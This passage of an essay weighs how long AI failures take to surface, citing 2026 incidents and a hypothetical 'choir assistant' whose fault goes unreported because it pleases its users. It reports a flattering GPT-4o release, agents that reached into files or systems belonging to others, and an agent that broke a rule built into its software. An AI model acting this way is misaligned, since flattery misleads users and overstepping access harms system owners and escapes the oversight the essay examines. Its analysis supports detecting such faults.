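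It is encouraging that all four cases came to light within months and that the companies admitted to them. OpenAI also withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But two of the failures took months to surface at companies with large security teams, even though each involved files or systems that belonged to someone else. An outside victim can have its own records and a strong reason to investigate. Discovering the September case depended less on a victim, but the agent had broken a rule that OpenAI had already built into its software.

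The choir assistant does not break into any system or violate any rule. The people it affects are its satisfied customers, so nobody may complain. A closer comparison is the apparent bug in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which harmed nobody outside the research and which its reviewers missed.

A list drawn up in October 2026 also can't include any failure from that year that will take two years to find, so it makes typical delays look shorter than they are. This matters because the chance that a fault stays hidden for the five years that the choir assistant needs depends heavily on the typical delay. If half of the faults still hidden came to light every three months, only about one in a million would last that long. If it took five years for half to come to light, one in two would. The incidents of 2026 suggest that three months may be roughly right for break-ins, but nobody has measured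 the period for faults that please the people they affect.
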